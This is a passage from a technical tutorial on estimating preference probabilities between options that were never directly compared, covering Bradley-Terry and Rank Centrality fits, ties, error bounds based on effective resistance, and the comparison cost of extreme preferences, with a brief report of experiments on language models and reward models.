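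The update raises A's score because A's opponents B and D now have above-average scores. It lowers the score of B, which won most of its comparisons against C, the weakest option.

| Round | A | B | C | D | p(A over C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1.350 | 1.050 | 0.320 | 1.280 | 0.808 |
| 2 | 1.694 | 0.916 | 0.236 | 1.273 | 0.878 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 0.839 | 0.209 | 1.281 | 0.900 |
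| 5 | 2.021 | 0.766 | 0.191 | 1.311 | 0.914 |
| 10 | 2.081 | 0.718 | 0.182 | 1.357 | 0.920 |

Further rounds leave p(A over C) at 0.920 to three decimal places. Only the ratios of the strengths matter, so C can be set to 1, and the other strengths then converge to 11.53 for A, 7.58 for D and 3.92 for B. The fitted 0.920 lies between the chain-rule estimates of 0.923 through B and 0.917 through D. The fit gives 0.341 for p(B over D), the other missing pair. It also changes the probabilities for the observed pairs slightly, for instance from 0.750 to 0.747 for A over B, because no set of scores reproduces all four observed shares exactly.

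The update uses only each option's total wins and the number of comparisons in each pair, not which options each one beat. Suppose A had beaten B 70 times and D 65 times, B had beaten C 75 times, and D had beaten C 93 times. All four totals would be the same as before, so the fitted p(A over C) would still be 0.920. But the path through B would now give 0.875 and the path through D 0.961, so the two would disagree much more than before. This disagreement would not show in the fitted scores, so an analyst has to compare the fitted probabilities with the observed shares, pair by pair.

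Zermelo's update can be slow. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, groups the same terms differently:

π_i = Σ [ w_ij π_j / (π_i + π_j) ] / Σ [ w_ji / (π_i + π_j) ]

This version reaches the same estimate as Zermelo's in fewer rounds. On simulated data with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, it took 12 rounds on average, while Zermelo's took 1,270. On records of dominance among 15 captive wolves, the figures were 145 and 2,410. If an option is unbeaten, Newman's form gives it infinite strength immediately, because the denominator is zero. Zermelo's form would need infinitely many rounds to reach the same result.

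The shape of the comparison graph also affects how fast the fitting converges. In *Convergence Rates of Gradient Descent and MM Algorithms for Bradley-Terry Models*, Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou (2020) prove that the error of Zermelo's update shrinks by a constant factor each round, and that this factor depends mainly on how tightly the graph connects the options. Fitting can therefore take a long time when only a few comparisons join two large groups, and stopping early would leave the gap between the groups wrong even if the scores within each group looked stable.

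### Rank Centrality

Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012), in *Rank Centrality*, estimate the same strengths by a different route. They imagine a walker who moves around the comparison graph and tends to move towards winners. The strengths are the shares of time that the walker spends at each option in the long run. The method has four steps:

1. For each compared pair, calculate the share of comparisons that each side won.
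2. Find the largest number of opponents that any option has. In the four-option data it is 2.
3. From the current option, let the walker move to each opponent with a probability equal to that opponent's share of wins against the current option, divided by the number from step 2. With the remaining probability, the walker stays put.
4. Calculate the long-run share of time at each option, either by applying the moves repeatedly to any starting distribution or by solving a set of linear equations.

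From A, for example, the walker moves to B with probability 0.25/2 = 0.125 and to D with probability 0.40/2 = 0.20, and otherwise stays at A. From C, it moves to B with probability 0.40 and to D with probability 0.44. In the long run, the walker spends 47.9% of the time at A, 31.7% at D, 16.1% at B and 4.2% at C. The odds of A over C are the ratio of A's share to C's, which is 11.44 before rounding, so p(A over C) is 0.920, the same as the maximum likelihood estimate to three decimals. The two methods differ a little more on p(B over D), where Rank Centrality gives 0.337.

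To see why this works, suppose the shares are exactly the Bradley-Terry probabilities and the walker spends time at each option in proportion to its strength. The rate of moves from i to j is then proportional to π_i × π_j/(π_i + π_j), and the rate from j to i is the same. Moves in the two directions therefore balance across every link, and the share of time at each option does not change. If the graph is connected, no other distribution of time stays unchanged. With real data, moves into and out of each option balance only in total, and the shares of time are estimates of the strengths.

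The original Rank Centrality method assumes that all compared pairs were compared equally often. In *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs*, Yang and Ma (2026) define a version for unequal numbers of comparisons, in which the walker's chance of taking a link between two options is also proportional to the number of times they were compared. They prove that on sufficiently well-connected graphs, both this version and maximum likelihood very probably give a unique, finite set of scores with bounded error.

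Rank Centrality still needs Ford's condition. A walker who reaches an unbeaten option never leaves it, so in the long run that option gets all of the walker's time. Even when the condition holds, too little data can produce strange rankings. On the NASCAR data, without the four drivers who always finished last, Negahban and colleagues found that the method put P. J. Jones and Scott Pruett first and second, though each had entered only one race and finished well in it.

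In simulations with 400 options, the method was about as accurate as maximum likelihood. Ranking by share of wins was less accurate, and with a fixed set of compared pairs its error did not shrink to zero however many times each pair was compared, because win share ignores the strength of the opponents. According to Fang and colleagues, recalculating the walker's rates from the latest strengths and repeating the process leads to the maximum likelihood estimate. Either method works for most purposes, though maximum likelihood extends more easily to ties and other complications.

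### When Ford's condition fails

The analyst can keep every score finite by adding something to the data or the model. One way is to subtract a penalty from the log-likelihood, usually λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores, where a larger λ pulls the scores closer together. This is the same as assuming, before seeing any comparisons, that the scores follow a normal distribution around zero, an assumption called a prior.

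Newman prefers a prior with a more concrete meaning. It treats every probability of beating an average player, from 0 to 1, as equally likely in advance. This affects the fit exactly as adding two fictitious games for each player against an average player would, one won and one lost. In the four-option data, with 400 real comparisons, it lowers p(A over C) by only about 0.003.

A single penalized estimate doesn't show which other values are almost as plausible. *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models* (2010) describes samplers that draw many sets of scores in proportion to their plausibility given the prior and the data. Each set implies a value for the missing probability, so the draws together give a distribution for it.

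Yan adds ε fictitious wins to each side of every compared pair, where ε can be a fraction. Each compared pair then has wins in both directions, so the scores are finite if the comparison graph is connected. If the graph is not connected, the fit still has no unique answer. This is an advantage over the other two remedies because it leaves the missing connection visible.

Under all these remedies, the missing probability depends on a number the analyst chose. For example, E won all ten of its comparisons with A. If we add ε wins to each side of that pair, the fitted odds of E over A become (10 + ε)/ε. Because E has no other link, its fitted odds over C are that figure multiplied by 11.53, the fitted odds of A over C.

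| Wins added to each side | p(E over A) | p(E over C) | C beats E about once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.917 | 0.992 | 128 |
| 0.5 | 0.955 | 0.996 | 243 |
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.9991 | 1,166 |
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.9999 | 11,500 |

The choice of ε does not affect whether E is estimated to be better than C, but it changes the estimated chance of an upset almost a hundredfold, and the data give no reason to prefer any row over the others.

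The choice matters more when a one-sided link is the only connection between two groups. In Yan's example, option 1 beat option 2 twice and lost once, option 4 beat option 3 twice and lost once, and option 1 won its only comparison with option 4. Options 2 and 4 were never compared. With ε = 0.01, the estimated probability that option 2 beats option 4 is 0.98. It drops to 0.85 with ε = 0.1, to 0.57 with ε = 1 and to 0.53 with ε = 2.

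An older variant adds ε wins to both sides of every pair, including pairs that never met, so it adds made-up comparisons for the pair being estimated. On the same results, it estimates the probability that option 2 is preferred to option 4 as 0.64 when ε is 0.1, but 0.49 when ε is 0.5. Yan's version always keeps option 2 ahead in this example.

It is therefore worth refitting with two or three penalty sizes and reporting all the results. If the decision changes with the penalty, it is more honest to report a bound than an estimate. If E's true chance of beating A were below 0.74, which corresponds to odds of about 2.9, E would win ten straight comparisons less than 5% of the time. Multiplying those odds by 11.53, the odds of A over C, gives about 33, so E should beat C at least 97% of the time. This bound relies on the Bradley-Terry model and treats the odds of A over C as exact. Strong transitivity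 alone gives a lower bound of 0.88, provided E is at least as good as A.

### Ties

The simplest way to handle a tie is to count it as half a win for each side, and every formula above still works unchanged. Butler and Whelan point out that this breaks the model's assumption of two possible outcomes, but find that it can work well for estimating strengths rather than probabilities.

A model from 1970 by the statistician Roger Davidson gives ties their own probability. The chances of a win for i, a win for j and a tie are in the ratio

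π_i : π_j : ν√(π_i π_j)

where ν measures how common ties are, and the fit estimates it along with the strengths. Ties are most likely between equals, and the odds among comparisons with a winner are still π_i/π_j, so the chain rule survives for those comparisons. In an alternative by Rao and Kupper, from 1967, the judge declares a tie whenever the perceived difference is below a threshold. The odds among comparisons with a winner are then longer than the ratio of strengths. Hunter shows that for either model, Ford's condition and at least one observed tie are enough to guarantee a finite best fit.

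When comparisons can end in ties, an analyst has to define what a preference probability means. Suppose A is 11.53 times as strong as C and the tie parameter ν in Davidson's model is 0.5, so two equally strong options tie in one comparison out of five. Under this model, A wins 81% of the time, C wins 7% and they tie 12%. The probability that A is preferred is 0.92 if ties are excluded and 0.87 if each tie counts as half a win.

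The half-win rule can also hide a failure of Ford's condition. If E had won ten comparisons with A and tied an eleventh, the rule would credit A with half a win, and the fitted odds would be a finite 21 to 1. Adding 0.5 fictitious wins for each option to the ten real wins gave the same odds, so a single tie can affect the estimate as much as a penalty does.

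## How large the error of an indirect estimate is

The fit in the last section estimated p(A over C) at 0.920. Anyone choosing between A and C also needs to know how far sampling error could have shifted that estimate. For a small comparison graph, we can calculate this in a few lines of arithmetic.

### The variance of one link

Suppose judges compare two options m times and prefer the first with probability p. The observed share of wins then has a variance of p(1 − p)/m. The chain rule uses the log-odds of that share, which near p change 1/(p(1 − p)) times as fast as the share itself. Variance grows with the square of this slope, so

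variance of the log-odds ≈ p(1 − p)/m × 1/(p(1 − p))² = 1/(m p(1 − p))

*Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) also treats the log-odds curve as a straight line near p, and does so for every link of a graph. It bounds the resulting error when the observed share differs from p by at most a fifth of p or of 1 − p, whichever is smaller. For D over C, that limit is 2.4 percentage points, but the standard error of the share is 3.2 points, so the approximation is a little rough for that link.

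If we put the observed share in place of p, the formula simplifies to 1/wins + 1/losses.

| Link | Wins and losses | Log-odds | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 75, 25 | 1.099 | 0.053 |
| B over C | 80, 20 | 1.386 | 0.063 |
| A over D | 60, 40 | 0.405 | 0.042 |
| D over C | 88, 12 | 1.992 | 0.095 |

The smaller of the win and loss counts contributes more to a link's variance. D lost only 12 times to C, and those losses account for 0.083 of the link's total variance of 0.095. With no losses, the variance would be infinite.

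### Adding links and combining paths

Each link's result comes from a separate set of judgements, so the errors are independent and their variances add along a path. The path from A to C through B has a variance of 0.053 + 0.063 = 0.116, and the path through D has 0.042 + 0.095 = 0.136.

To combine the two paths, we weight each by the inverse of its variance, which gives 54% to the path through B and 46% to the path through D. The combined variance is

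1 / (1/0.116 + 1/0.136) = 0.063

so the standard error is 0.25. The paths' log-odds of 2.485 and 2.398 average out at 2.44, which is a probability of 0.92, the same as the fitted value. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 1.95 to 2.94 in log-odds, so p(A over C) lies between about 0.88 and 0.95.

For the other missing pair, the same steps give p(D over B) = 0.66, with an interval from 0.55 to 0.76. This is fairly strong evidence that D is better, but 400 comparisons are too few to determine whether D wins at least 60% of the time, even if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right.

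The path variances also show how much disagreement between paths to expect from chance. The log-odds estimates of 2.485 and 2.398 differ by 0.09, with a standard error of √(0.116 + 0.136) = 0.50, so chance easily explains the gap. In the altered data from the last section, which had the same win totals, the paths gave odds of 7 and about 25. These differ by 1.26 in log-odds, with a standard error of 0.55, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time.

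### The comparison graph as an electrical circuit

Electrical resistances combine by the same two rules. Resistances in a row add up, and for separate routes between the same two points, the inverses of the resistances add up. The statistician Gerta Rücker pointed this out in 2012 for network meta-analysis, the branch of medical statistics that compares treatments through chains of trials. *The bipartite structure of treatment-trial networks reveals the flow of information* (2025) restates Rücker's analogy, in which each link is a resistor whose resistance equals the variance of the direct estimate.

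The circuit analogy is useful because most comparison graphs don't split into separate paths. If judges had also compared B with D, the routes from A to C would share links, and the two rules would no longer be enough. The effective resistance between A and C would still approximate the variance of the estimated score difference. It is the voltage between A and C when one unit of current enters at A and leaves at C, and software finds it by solving one set of linear equations.

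*Network meta‐analysis and random walks* (Davies, Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 2022) explains that the current through a link equals the weight of that link's direct estimate in the final answer. In the four-option data, 0.54 of the current flows through B. If a careless judge raised the direct estimate of the log-odds of A over B by 0.1, the estimate for A against C would rise by 0.054. Medical reviewers use such weights to trace how a biased trial affects the estimates for treatments it never tested. Davies and colleagues apply the method to 11 treatments for depression, where trials had directly compared only 20 of the 55 pairs.

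They also describe the current as a random walk. The walker starts at A, stops at C, and chooses each next link with a probability proportional to the inverse of its variance. The current through a link is the net number of times the walker is expected to cross it. (This is a different walk from the one in Rank Centrality.)

We can use the circuit to decide where more comparisons would help. The table shows how 100 extra comparisons on one link would change the standard error for A against C if the shares stayed the same.

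| Extra 100 comparisons | Standard error for A against C |
|---|---|
| None | 0.250 |
| B with D | 0.248 |
| A with D | 0.240 |
| A with B | 0.232 |
| B with C | 0.228 |
| D with C | 0.224 |
| A with C | 0.207 |

Extra comparisons never increase an effective resistance, a rule that Han and colleagues call Rayleigh's monotonicity principle, but some barely reduce it. When current flows from A to C, for example, B and D are at nearly the same voltage, so a link between them carries almost no current.

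### What an indirect comparison costs

In this table, comparing A and C directly gives the smallest error for a fixed number of comparisons, though the advantage is smaller than one might expect. By a standard rule in medicine, an indirect estimate needs four times as many trials as a direct one to be equally precise. *Sample size and power considerations in network meta-analysis* derives this rule by assuming that every trial has the same variance. Splitting the trials equally between two links doubles the variance of each link's estimate, and adding the two estimates doubles the variance again.

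In the four-option data, the 400 indirect comparisons give as precise an estimate as about 217 direct comparisons of A with C, compared with the 100 the rule would suggest. A beats C so often that most direct results are predictable, while the steps in between are closer to even, so each comparison gives more information. This advantage depends on the model being right.

The calculation also assumes that chance is the only source of error. In medicine, a treatment's effect varies from one trial to the next, because patients and procedures differ. To account for this, the random-effects model that Davies and colleagues use in *Network Meta-Analysis* (2022) adds a separate variance, τ², to the variance of each trial. Preference data have the same problem if a different panel judged each link.

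Suppose the panels differed with a standard deviation of 0.2 in log-odds, which adds 0.04 to the variance of every link. The standard error for A against C would rise from 0.25 to 0.32, and the interval would widen to between 0.86 and 0.96. The standard error could not fall below 0.20 without more panels, even with unlimited comparisons from these four.

### Intervals belong on the log-odds scale

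Converting the standard error into a probability, then adding it to and subtracting it from 0.92, introduces a small error when each link has 100 comparisons. It gives a range of 0.88 to 0.96 instead of 0.88 to 0.95.

With ten comparisons per link and about the same shares, the standard error would be 0.79 in log-odds. The interval would run from 0.89 to 4.00 in log-odds, or from 0.71 to 0.98 in probability. The shortcut gives 0.81 to 1.03, which starts much too high and includes impossible probabilities above 1. An analyst should therefore build the interval from the score difference and convert only its two ends to probabilities. When some links have only one or two losses, even this interval is rough, because the estimated log-odds no longer vary symmetrically.

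### How the shape of the graph matters

With many options, the choice of pairs can matter more than the number of comparisons. Suppose there are 100 options of about equal strength and we can make 9,900 comparisons.

| Design | Comparisons per link | Standard error of a score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 2 | 0.20 for any pair |
| One central option against each of the others | 100 | 0.28 for two outer options |
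| A chain, with neighbours only | 100 | 0.20 for neighbours, 1.99 for the two ends |

For the two ends of the chain, a 95% interval around an even preference would run from 0.02 to 0.98, so we would learn almost nothing about that pair from almost 10,000 comparisons. The star keeps errors small because any two outer options are only two links apart, through the central option. This accuracy depends on the score model, because strong transitivity alone doesn't determine the preferences between outer options.

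Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, studied the general effect of the comparison graph's shape on error, for a class of score models that includes Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's Case V. They measured the squared error summed over all the scores, and asked how small the best estimator can make it when the true scores are least favourable.

The size of the error depends on a matrix called the graph Laplacian, which has a row and a column for each option. The diagonal entry for an option is the share of all comparisons that involve it, and the entry for a pair is minus that pair's share. The matrix's second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂, is called the spectral gap. It is close to zero when only a few comparisons join two large parts of the graph.

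With n options and N comparisons in total, the worst-case error of maximum likelihood is at most a constant times n/(λ₂N). No estimator on any graph can do better than a constant times n²/N. Several designs reach this limit:

- comparing every pair;
- a star;
- two groups with every comparison between them and none within;
- an expander, which is a sparse graph where every group of options has many links to the rest.

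For a chain, a ring, or two fully compared groups joined by one link, the error is at least of order n³/N, so it grows with the number of options. In simulations by Shah and colleagues, the error followed the same pattern and was lowest for the star and the complete graph.

The error is concentrated in the pairs that judges did not compare. When Shah and colleagues instead weighted each pair's error by how often the pair was compared, the error was of order n/N for every connected graph. Testing a model on new comparisons of the same pairs may therefore not reveal how poor its indirect estimates are. In the chain of 100 options, each compared pair has a standard error of 0.20, so the predictions for those pairs look good even though the estimate for the two ends is too imprecise to be useful.

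Shah and colleagues conjectured that the best achievable error is proportional to the sum of the inverses of the Laplacian's non-zero eigenvalues. For a given number of options, that sum is proportional to the average effective resistance over all pairs. Hendrickx and colleagues later found a similar result for the Bradley-Terry model, showing that when every link has many comparisons, the relative error of the estimated strengths scales with the square root of the graph's resistance. They proved an upper bound on the error of their own method, which fits scores to the observed log-odds by least squares, and a lower bound for every method. The two bounds match apart from logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the ratio of the largest strength to the smallest. On a chain of n options, their upper bound grows with √n, whereas the earlier guarantee for Rank Centrality grew with n².

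### A bound for every pair

An average over pairs says little about the particular pair that an analyst cares about. In October 2026, Han and colleagues published a bound for the Bradley-Terry model that covers each pair separately, whether or not its members ever met. Write s for the true scores, ŝ for the maximum likelihood estimates and κ for the score range. Then

|(ŝ_i − ŝ_j) − (s_i − s_j)| ≤ c × [ √(e^κ R_ij ln n) + e^κ (ln n)² / λ₂ ]

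Here R_ij is the effective resistance between i and j, and c is an unspecified constant. Each link has weight m p(1 − p), the inverse of its variance. The spectral gap λ₂ comes from the Laplacian with these weights, without dividing by the total number of comparisons.

The R_ij term is the chance error that the circuit calculation measures. The λ₂ term accounts for the curvature of the link function, which that calculation leaves out, and it is the same for every pair in the graph.

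The theorem mainly assumes that the score range stays bounded as the number of options, n, grows, and that λ₂ grows faster than (ln n)². For large n, the bound then holds for all pairs at once with a probability of at least 1 − 1/n². The theorem applies even when some options have far more comparisons than others, which earlier results often ruled out.

Han and colleagues also give an approximation for large, well-connected graphs with at most one comparison per pair. If every link has a resistance of 1, the effective resistance between options i and j is close to 1/d_i + 1/d_j, where d_i and d_j are their numbers of opponents. To estimate a missing pair in such a graph, it is therefore enough for both options to have many opponents, and it matters little whether those opponents are the same.

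The bound describes how errors shrink as data accumulate, but it is far too loose to serve as a margin of error. The paper's tennis example shows this with 124,005 men's professional matches among 1,076 players from 1980 to 2024. Only about 11% of the possible pairs ever met. The score range is 4.96, so e^κ is about 143, and λ₂ is about 2, far below (ln n)², which is about 49. The λ₂ term is about 3,400 log-odds units before it is multiplied by the unknown constant.

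The actual errors were much smaller. Han and colleagues treated the fitted scores as true, simulated new results for the same schedule 1,000 times, and refitted the model each time. The standard errors for 90% of pairs were between 0.15 and 0.45. For an even match, a standard error of 0.15 gives a 95% interval for the win probability of 0.43 to 0.57, and 0.45 gives one of 0.29 to 0.71. They also checked the 95% intervals for nine pairs of players, four of which had never met. These contained the true score difference in 93.6% to 96.4% of the simulations. Because the Bradley-Terry model generated the results, this supports the error calculation but does not test whether the model describes tennis.

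### When the normal interval is justified

The interval in these simulations is the same one we used for A against C:

(ŝ_i − ŝ_j) ± 1.96 × √R̂_ij

where R̂_ij is the effective resistance calculated from the fitted probabilities. With a few options and many comparisons on every link, standard large-sample theory supports it. When the number of options also grows, Han and colleagues prove that it is valid for a pair chosen in advance if λ₂² × R_ij grows faster than (ln n)⁴.

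The condition requires R_ij to be large enough, so, surprisingly, the interval is most likely to fail for the pairs with the most data. In the paper's example, two hubs are each compared L times with every one of the n − 2 other options, but never with each other. One hub wins each comparison with probability 2/3, and the other with probability 1/3. The estimated gap between the hubs has a standard error of 3/√((n − 2)L) and a bias of about 3/(4L).

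The bias arises because curvature makes the estimated gap slightly too wide on average. Adding more intermediate options averages out the chance error but not the bias, which is the same along every path. With 2,048 options and 100 comparisons per link, the standard error is 0.0066 and the bias is 0.0075, so a nominal 95% interval would contain the true gap only about 80% of the time. This bias hardly matters for the estimate itself, because it changes a preference probability of 0.80 by only about a tenth of a percentage point, but it does matter if someone uses the narrow interval to claim a tiny difference.

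Simulations on random graphs showed the same trade-off. In a graph of 8,192 options, Han and colleagues gave 20 options many more opponents than the rest. The average error for pairs among the 20 fell from 0.34 to 0.039, but the intervals for those pairs became much less reliable. Intervals for pairs among the other options still contained the true value close to 95% of the time.

An interval for one pair chosen in advance also does not bound the error for the worst pair in the table. In a simulated graph of 2,048 options with about 34 opponents each, the largest error over all pairs averaged 4.08 log-odds units, although the true scores spanned only about 3. With 16,384 options and about 96 opponents each, the average largest error was 2.31. An analyst who searches a large table for the most striking estimate between options that were never compared will probably select a pair with one of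 these large errors.

### When a link is nearly certain

A small error in one link can also become a large error in the estimate. Under Bradley-Terry, a small change in p(A over B) changes the log-odds of that link by 1/(p(A over B)(1 − p(A over B))) times as much. The log-odds of A over C then change by the same amount, and converting back to a probability multiplies the change by p(A over C)(1 − p(A over C)). The sensitivity of the estimate to the link is therefore

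p(A over C)(1 − p(A over C)) / [p(A over B)(1 − p(A over B))]

For the path through B in the four-option data, this ratio is 0.071/0.1875 = 0.38, so an error of one percentage point in A over B moves the estimate by 0.38 points. An error in a link shrinks when the preference between A and C is more lopsided than that link, and grows when the preference is closer to even. The second case arises when the other link cancels much of the first, typically because two strong options have both almost always beaten the same weak one.

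Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the sensitivity has no upper limit, so for any number M, a small change in one link probability can move the estimate more than M times as much. This holds for every link function that meets the conditions of their chain rule, because all such curves flatten out near 0 and 1. Under Bradley-Terry, for M above 1, the sensitivity to the probability that A beats B exceeds M only if B beats C less than 1/(1 + M) of the time and A beats B often enough, or in the mirror-image case. If both link probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the sensitivity would exceed 2 in about 7% of cases and 10 in about 0.3%.

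The main example has three options, X, Y and Z. In the data, X beats Y 99% of the time and Y beats Z 2% of the time. Two models learn the 2% figure exactly, but one overestimates the 99% figure by 1% and the other underestimates it by 1%.

| p(X over Y) | p(Y over Z) | p(X over Z), Bradley-Terry | p(X over Z), Thurstone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9801 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
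| 0.9999 | 0.02 | 0.995 | 0.95 |

One model thus gives X and Z equal chances of being preferred, while the other gives X a probability close to 1. For the bottom row, Xu and Kankanhalli give 0.96 in one place and 0.95 in another, but their Bradley-Terry equation yields 0.995, so the effect is larger than they report.

Sampling error alone makes such a chain nearly useless. With 100 comparisons per link, the expected counts are 99 wins and one loss for X against Y, and two wins and 98 losses for Y against Z. The variance of the estimated log-odds is 1.01 + 0.51 = 1.52, and the 95% interval for p(X over Z) runs from about 0.15 to 0.96. One hundred direct comparisons would estimate that probability to within about nine percentage points. The poor chain has less effect on the estimate when a better path also connects X and Z, because a fit gives the chain little weight. If that path were as good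 as the one between A and C, the chain through Y would receive only 4% of the weight.

Xu and Kankanhalli focus mainly on a different source of error. Random steps in training or the choice of settings can make a model's learned probabilities differ from the shares in its data, and collecting more data may not remove the difference. They see a trade-off between representing very strong preferences accurately and keeping the predictions for other pairs stable.

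One suggestion is that rankings of three or more options could help. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings by choosing the best option, then the best of those left, and so on, each time with probabilities proportional to strength. For every M above 1, the combinations of probabilities that make a ranking's probability M-sensitive cover a smaller area than the corresponding combinations for a pair. This is weaker support for rankings than it seems, because the probability of a complete ranking is a different and usually smaller quantity than the probability of a preference between two options. Plackett-Luce also gives the same formula as Bradley-Terry for any two options, so p(X over Z) remains just as sensitive to errors in the scores. Rankings may still help by providing more information per judgement, but they cost more to collect.

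### Does this happen in trained models?

The theorem concerns the equations, so Xu and Kankanhalli also ran experiments on language models. They created artificial data about preferences between dogs, cats and birds. One animal was preferred to a second in 99% of the examples comparing them, the second was preferred to the third in a share that varied from 0% to 100%, and no example compared the first with the third. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model, with direct preference optimization, a method that learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. They asked each trained model 200 times which animal it preferred.

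Small changes in the data could swing a learned preference from near 0 to near 1. A second model, Zephyr-7B-alpha, behaved similarly. When the first link was 50% instead of 99%, the preference for the missing pair changed more gradually. The theory fits the results only partly, because some large swings occurred where the equations did not predict them. The authors suggest existing biases in the language models or difficulties in training may be responsible. A language model's answers about pets also need not follow a score model, so the experiment shows instability without isolating its cause.

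The other test used reward models, which do assign a score to every answer. In 21% of 8,552 pairs of chatbot answers, a reward model from the chipmaker Nvidia assigned a probability of at least 0.99 to the answer that people had chosen. An older model from the OpenAssistant project did so in 2% of the pairs. How often near-certain links occur therefore depends heavily on the model.

The researchers then built one example with the Nvidia model from a prompt that asked for harmful information. The model gave a short refusal a 0.9993 probability of being preferred to a long harmful answer, and gave a slightly reworded refusal 0.9820. Against a shorter harmful answer, the probability was 0.95 for the original refusal but only 0.44 for the reworded one. The researchers chose the wording to produce this result, so the example doesn't show how common such reversals are. But it illustrates that a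 large change in score can barely change a probability near 1. In log-odds, 0.9993 is 7.3 and 0.9820 is 4.0, so the rewording lowered the refusal's score by 3.3, more than the whole score range of the four-option data.

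## How many comparisons extreme preferences require

The number of comparisons that an extreme preference requires depends on whether we need to know its probability or its log-odds.

### A probability near 1 is cheap to establish, but its log-odds are not

Suppose X scores 8 log-odds units above Z, so that Z wins about one comparison in 3,000. Five straight wins for X are enough to reject an even preference at the usual 5% level, because an even preference would produce them only one time in 32. About 300 straight wins would show that X wins at least 99% of the time, and X has a 90% chance of winning the first 300 comparisons. Estimating the log-odds with a standard error of 0.3 takes about 33,000 comparisons.

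The last figure comes from the variance of a single link, 1/(m p(1 − p)) for m comparisons. Under Bradley-Terry, a score gap of Δ makes 1/(p(1 − p)) equal to 2 + 2cosh Δ, where cosh Δ is the average of e^Δ and e^−Δ. A standard error of 0.3 is a variance of 0.09, so

m = (2 + 2cosh Δ) / 0.09

| Score gap | X wins | Comparisons needed | Expected upsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 44 | 22 |
| 2 | 88% | 106 | 13 |
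| 4 | 98.2% | 629 | 11 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 4,500 | 11 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 33,000 | 11 |

For large gaps, the analyst needs to see about 11 upsets, however rare they are. Each extra unit of score gap makes upsets about 2.7 times rarer, so the analyst needs about 2.7 times as many comparisons. Even with 11 upsets, the estimate is fairly imprecise. At a gap of 8, the 95% interval for Z's chance of winning runs from about 1 in 5,400 to 1 in 1,700.

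The error in the probability itself shrinks as the preference becomes more extreme. With 100 comparisons, the standard error of the observed share is 5 percentage points for an even preference and 0.2 points at a log-odds gap of 8. Someone who only has to choose between X and Z can stop collecting comparisons early. The log-odds matter if the unlikely outcome would have very serious consequences, or if the pair is used to estimate a preference involving some other option.

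If n comparisons produce no upset, they give only a lower limit on the gap. An upset chance above about 3/n would have produced at least one upset 95% of the time, so the data support a gap of at least about ln(n/3). This limit is 3.5 after 100 comparisons, 5.8 after 1,000 and 8.1 after 10,000, so making ten times as many comparisons raises it by only 2.3.

### Going through intermediate options

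Intermediate options can remove this exponential growth. Suppose k − 1 options lie between X and Z and divide the gap into k equal steps. Each link then has a gap of Δ/k, and upsets are much more common. The variances of the k links add up, so each link needs k times as many comparisons as it would need alone. There are k links, so the total is

k² × (2 + 2cosh(Δ/k)) / 0.09

For a gap of 8, this gives:

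| Steps | Gap per step | Stronger option wins | Total comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 99.97% | 33,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 98.2% | 2,520 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 93.5% | 1,650 |
| 4 | 2 | 88.1% | 1,690 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 83.2% | 1,990 |
| 8 | 1 | 73.1% | 3,620 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 62.2% | 12,100 |

Adding one option halfway between the two options cuts the number of comparisons required by more than 90%. Beyond four steps, the number rises again because the errors from each step accumulate.

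The best step size x minimizes (2 + 2cosh x)/x², which gives x ≈ 2.4, where the stronger option wins 92% of the time. Steps of that size require about 25Δ² comparisons in total, where Δ is the gap between the two ends. At a gap of 12, five steps need about 3,600 comparisons, while comparing the two ends directly would take 1.8 million.

Moderate preferences are best estimated by comparing the two options directly. Adding one option halfway between them starts to save comparisons only at a gap of about 3.3, which is a preference of 96.5%. The gap between A and C in the four-option data was only 2.44, so comparing them directly was the most efficient choice.

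The steps don't have to be equal. If the only available intermediate divides the gap of 8 into 6 and 2, the chain needs about 6,000 comparisons in total with the best allocation, which puts 87% of them on the wider step. An analyst can also divide the same comparisons among several parallel chains and check the chains against one another. If the chains have equal steps, this doesn't change the standard error.

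Careless judges are another reason to prefer short steps. If judges answered at random in 1% of comparisons, nearly all the upsets in a head-to-head test of X and Z would be mistakes, and the observed preference would settle near 99.5%. The estimated gap would be 5.2 instead of 8, and more comparisons would not correct it. With three steps, the same carelessness barely changes the observed shares, and the estimated gap is 7.8.

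These savings all require suitable intermediates, which may not exist if the options fall into a very good group and a very bad one. They also require the Bradley-Terry model to hold along the whole chain. If a different panel judges each link and the panels differ as in the last section's example, each link adds 0.04 to the variance. The standard error is then 0.46 for a three-step chain and 0.36 for a head-to-head test, so the chain loses some of its advantage.

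A consistent distortion, such as the one Bakshi and colleagues found between closely related models, would be worse because it adds up in one direction. A chain of such models would overstate the gap between its two ends. If each of three steps were too wide by 0.3, the total would be too wide by 0.9, or three times the standard error, and the standard error would not reflect this bias.

### Guarantees that depend on the whole score range

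Theorems about large comparison graphs also contain exponentials, but they differ in which gap appears in the exponent. Some use the whole score range κ, even if nobody compared the best option with the worst. Others use only the gaps between options that judges compared.

The guarantee that Yang and Ma proved in October 2026 for maximum likelihood and Rank Centrality is of the first kind. It bounds the largest error in any score. Let λ be the spectral gap of the comparison graph when each link counts as many times as judges compared it. If λ is at least a constant times e^(2κ) ln n, then with high probability every score's error is at most

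constant × e^κ × (ln n)^1.5 / √λ

To keep the guaranteed error fixed, λ must grow with e^(2κ), where κ is the score range. Each extra unit of score range therefore multiplies the required comparisons by about 7.4, compared with 2.7 in the head-to-head calculation. (The paper uses κ for the exponential of the score range, so its formulas have κ² and κ in place of e^(2κ) and e^κ.)

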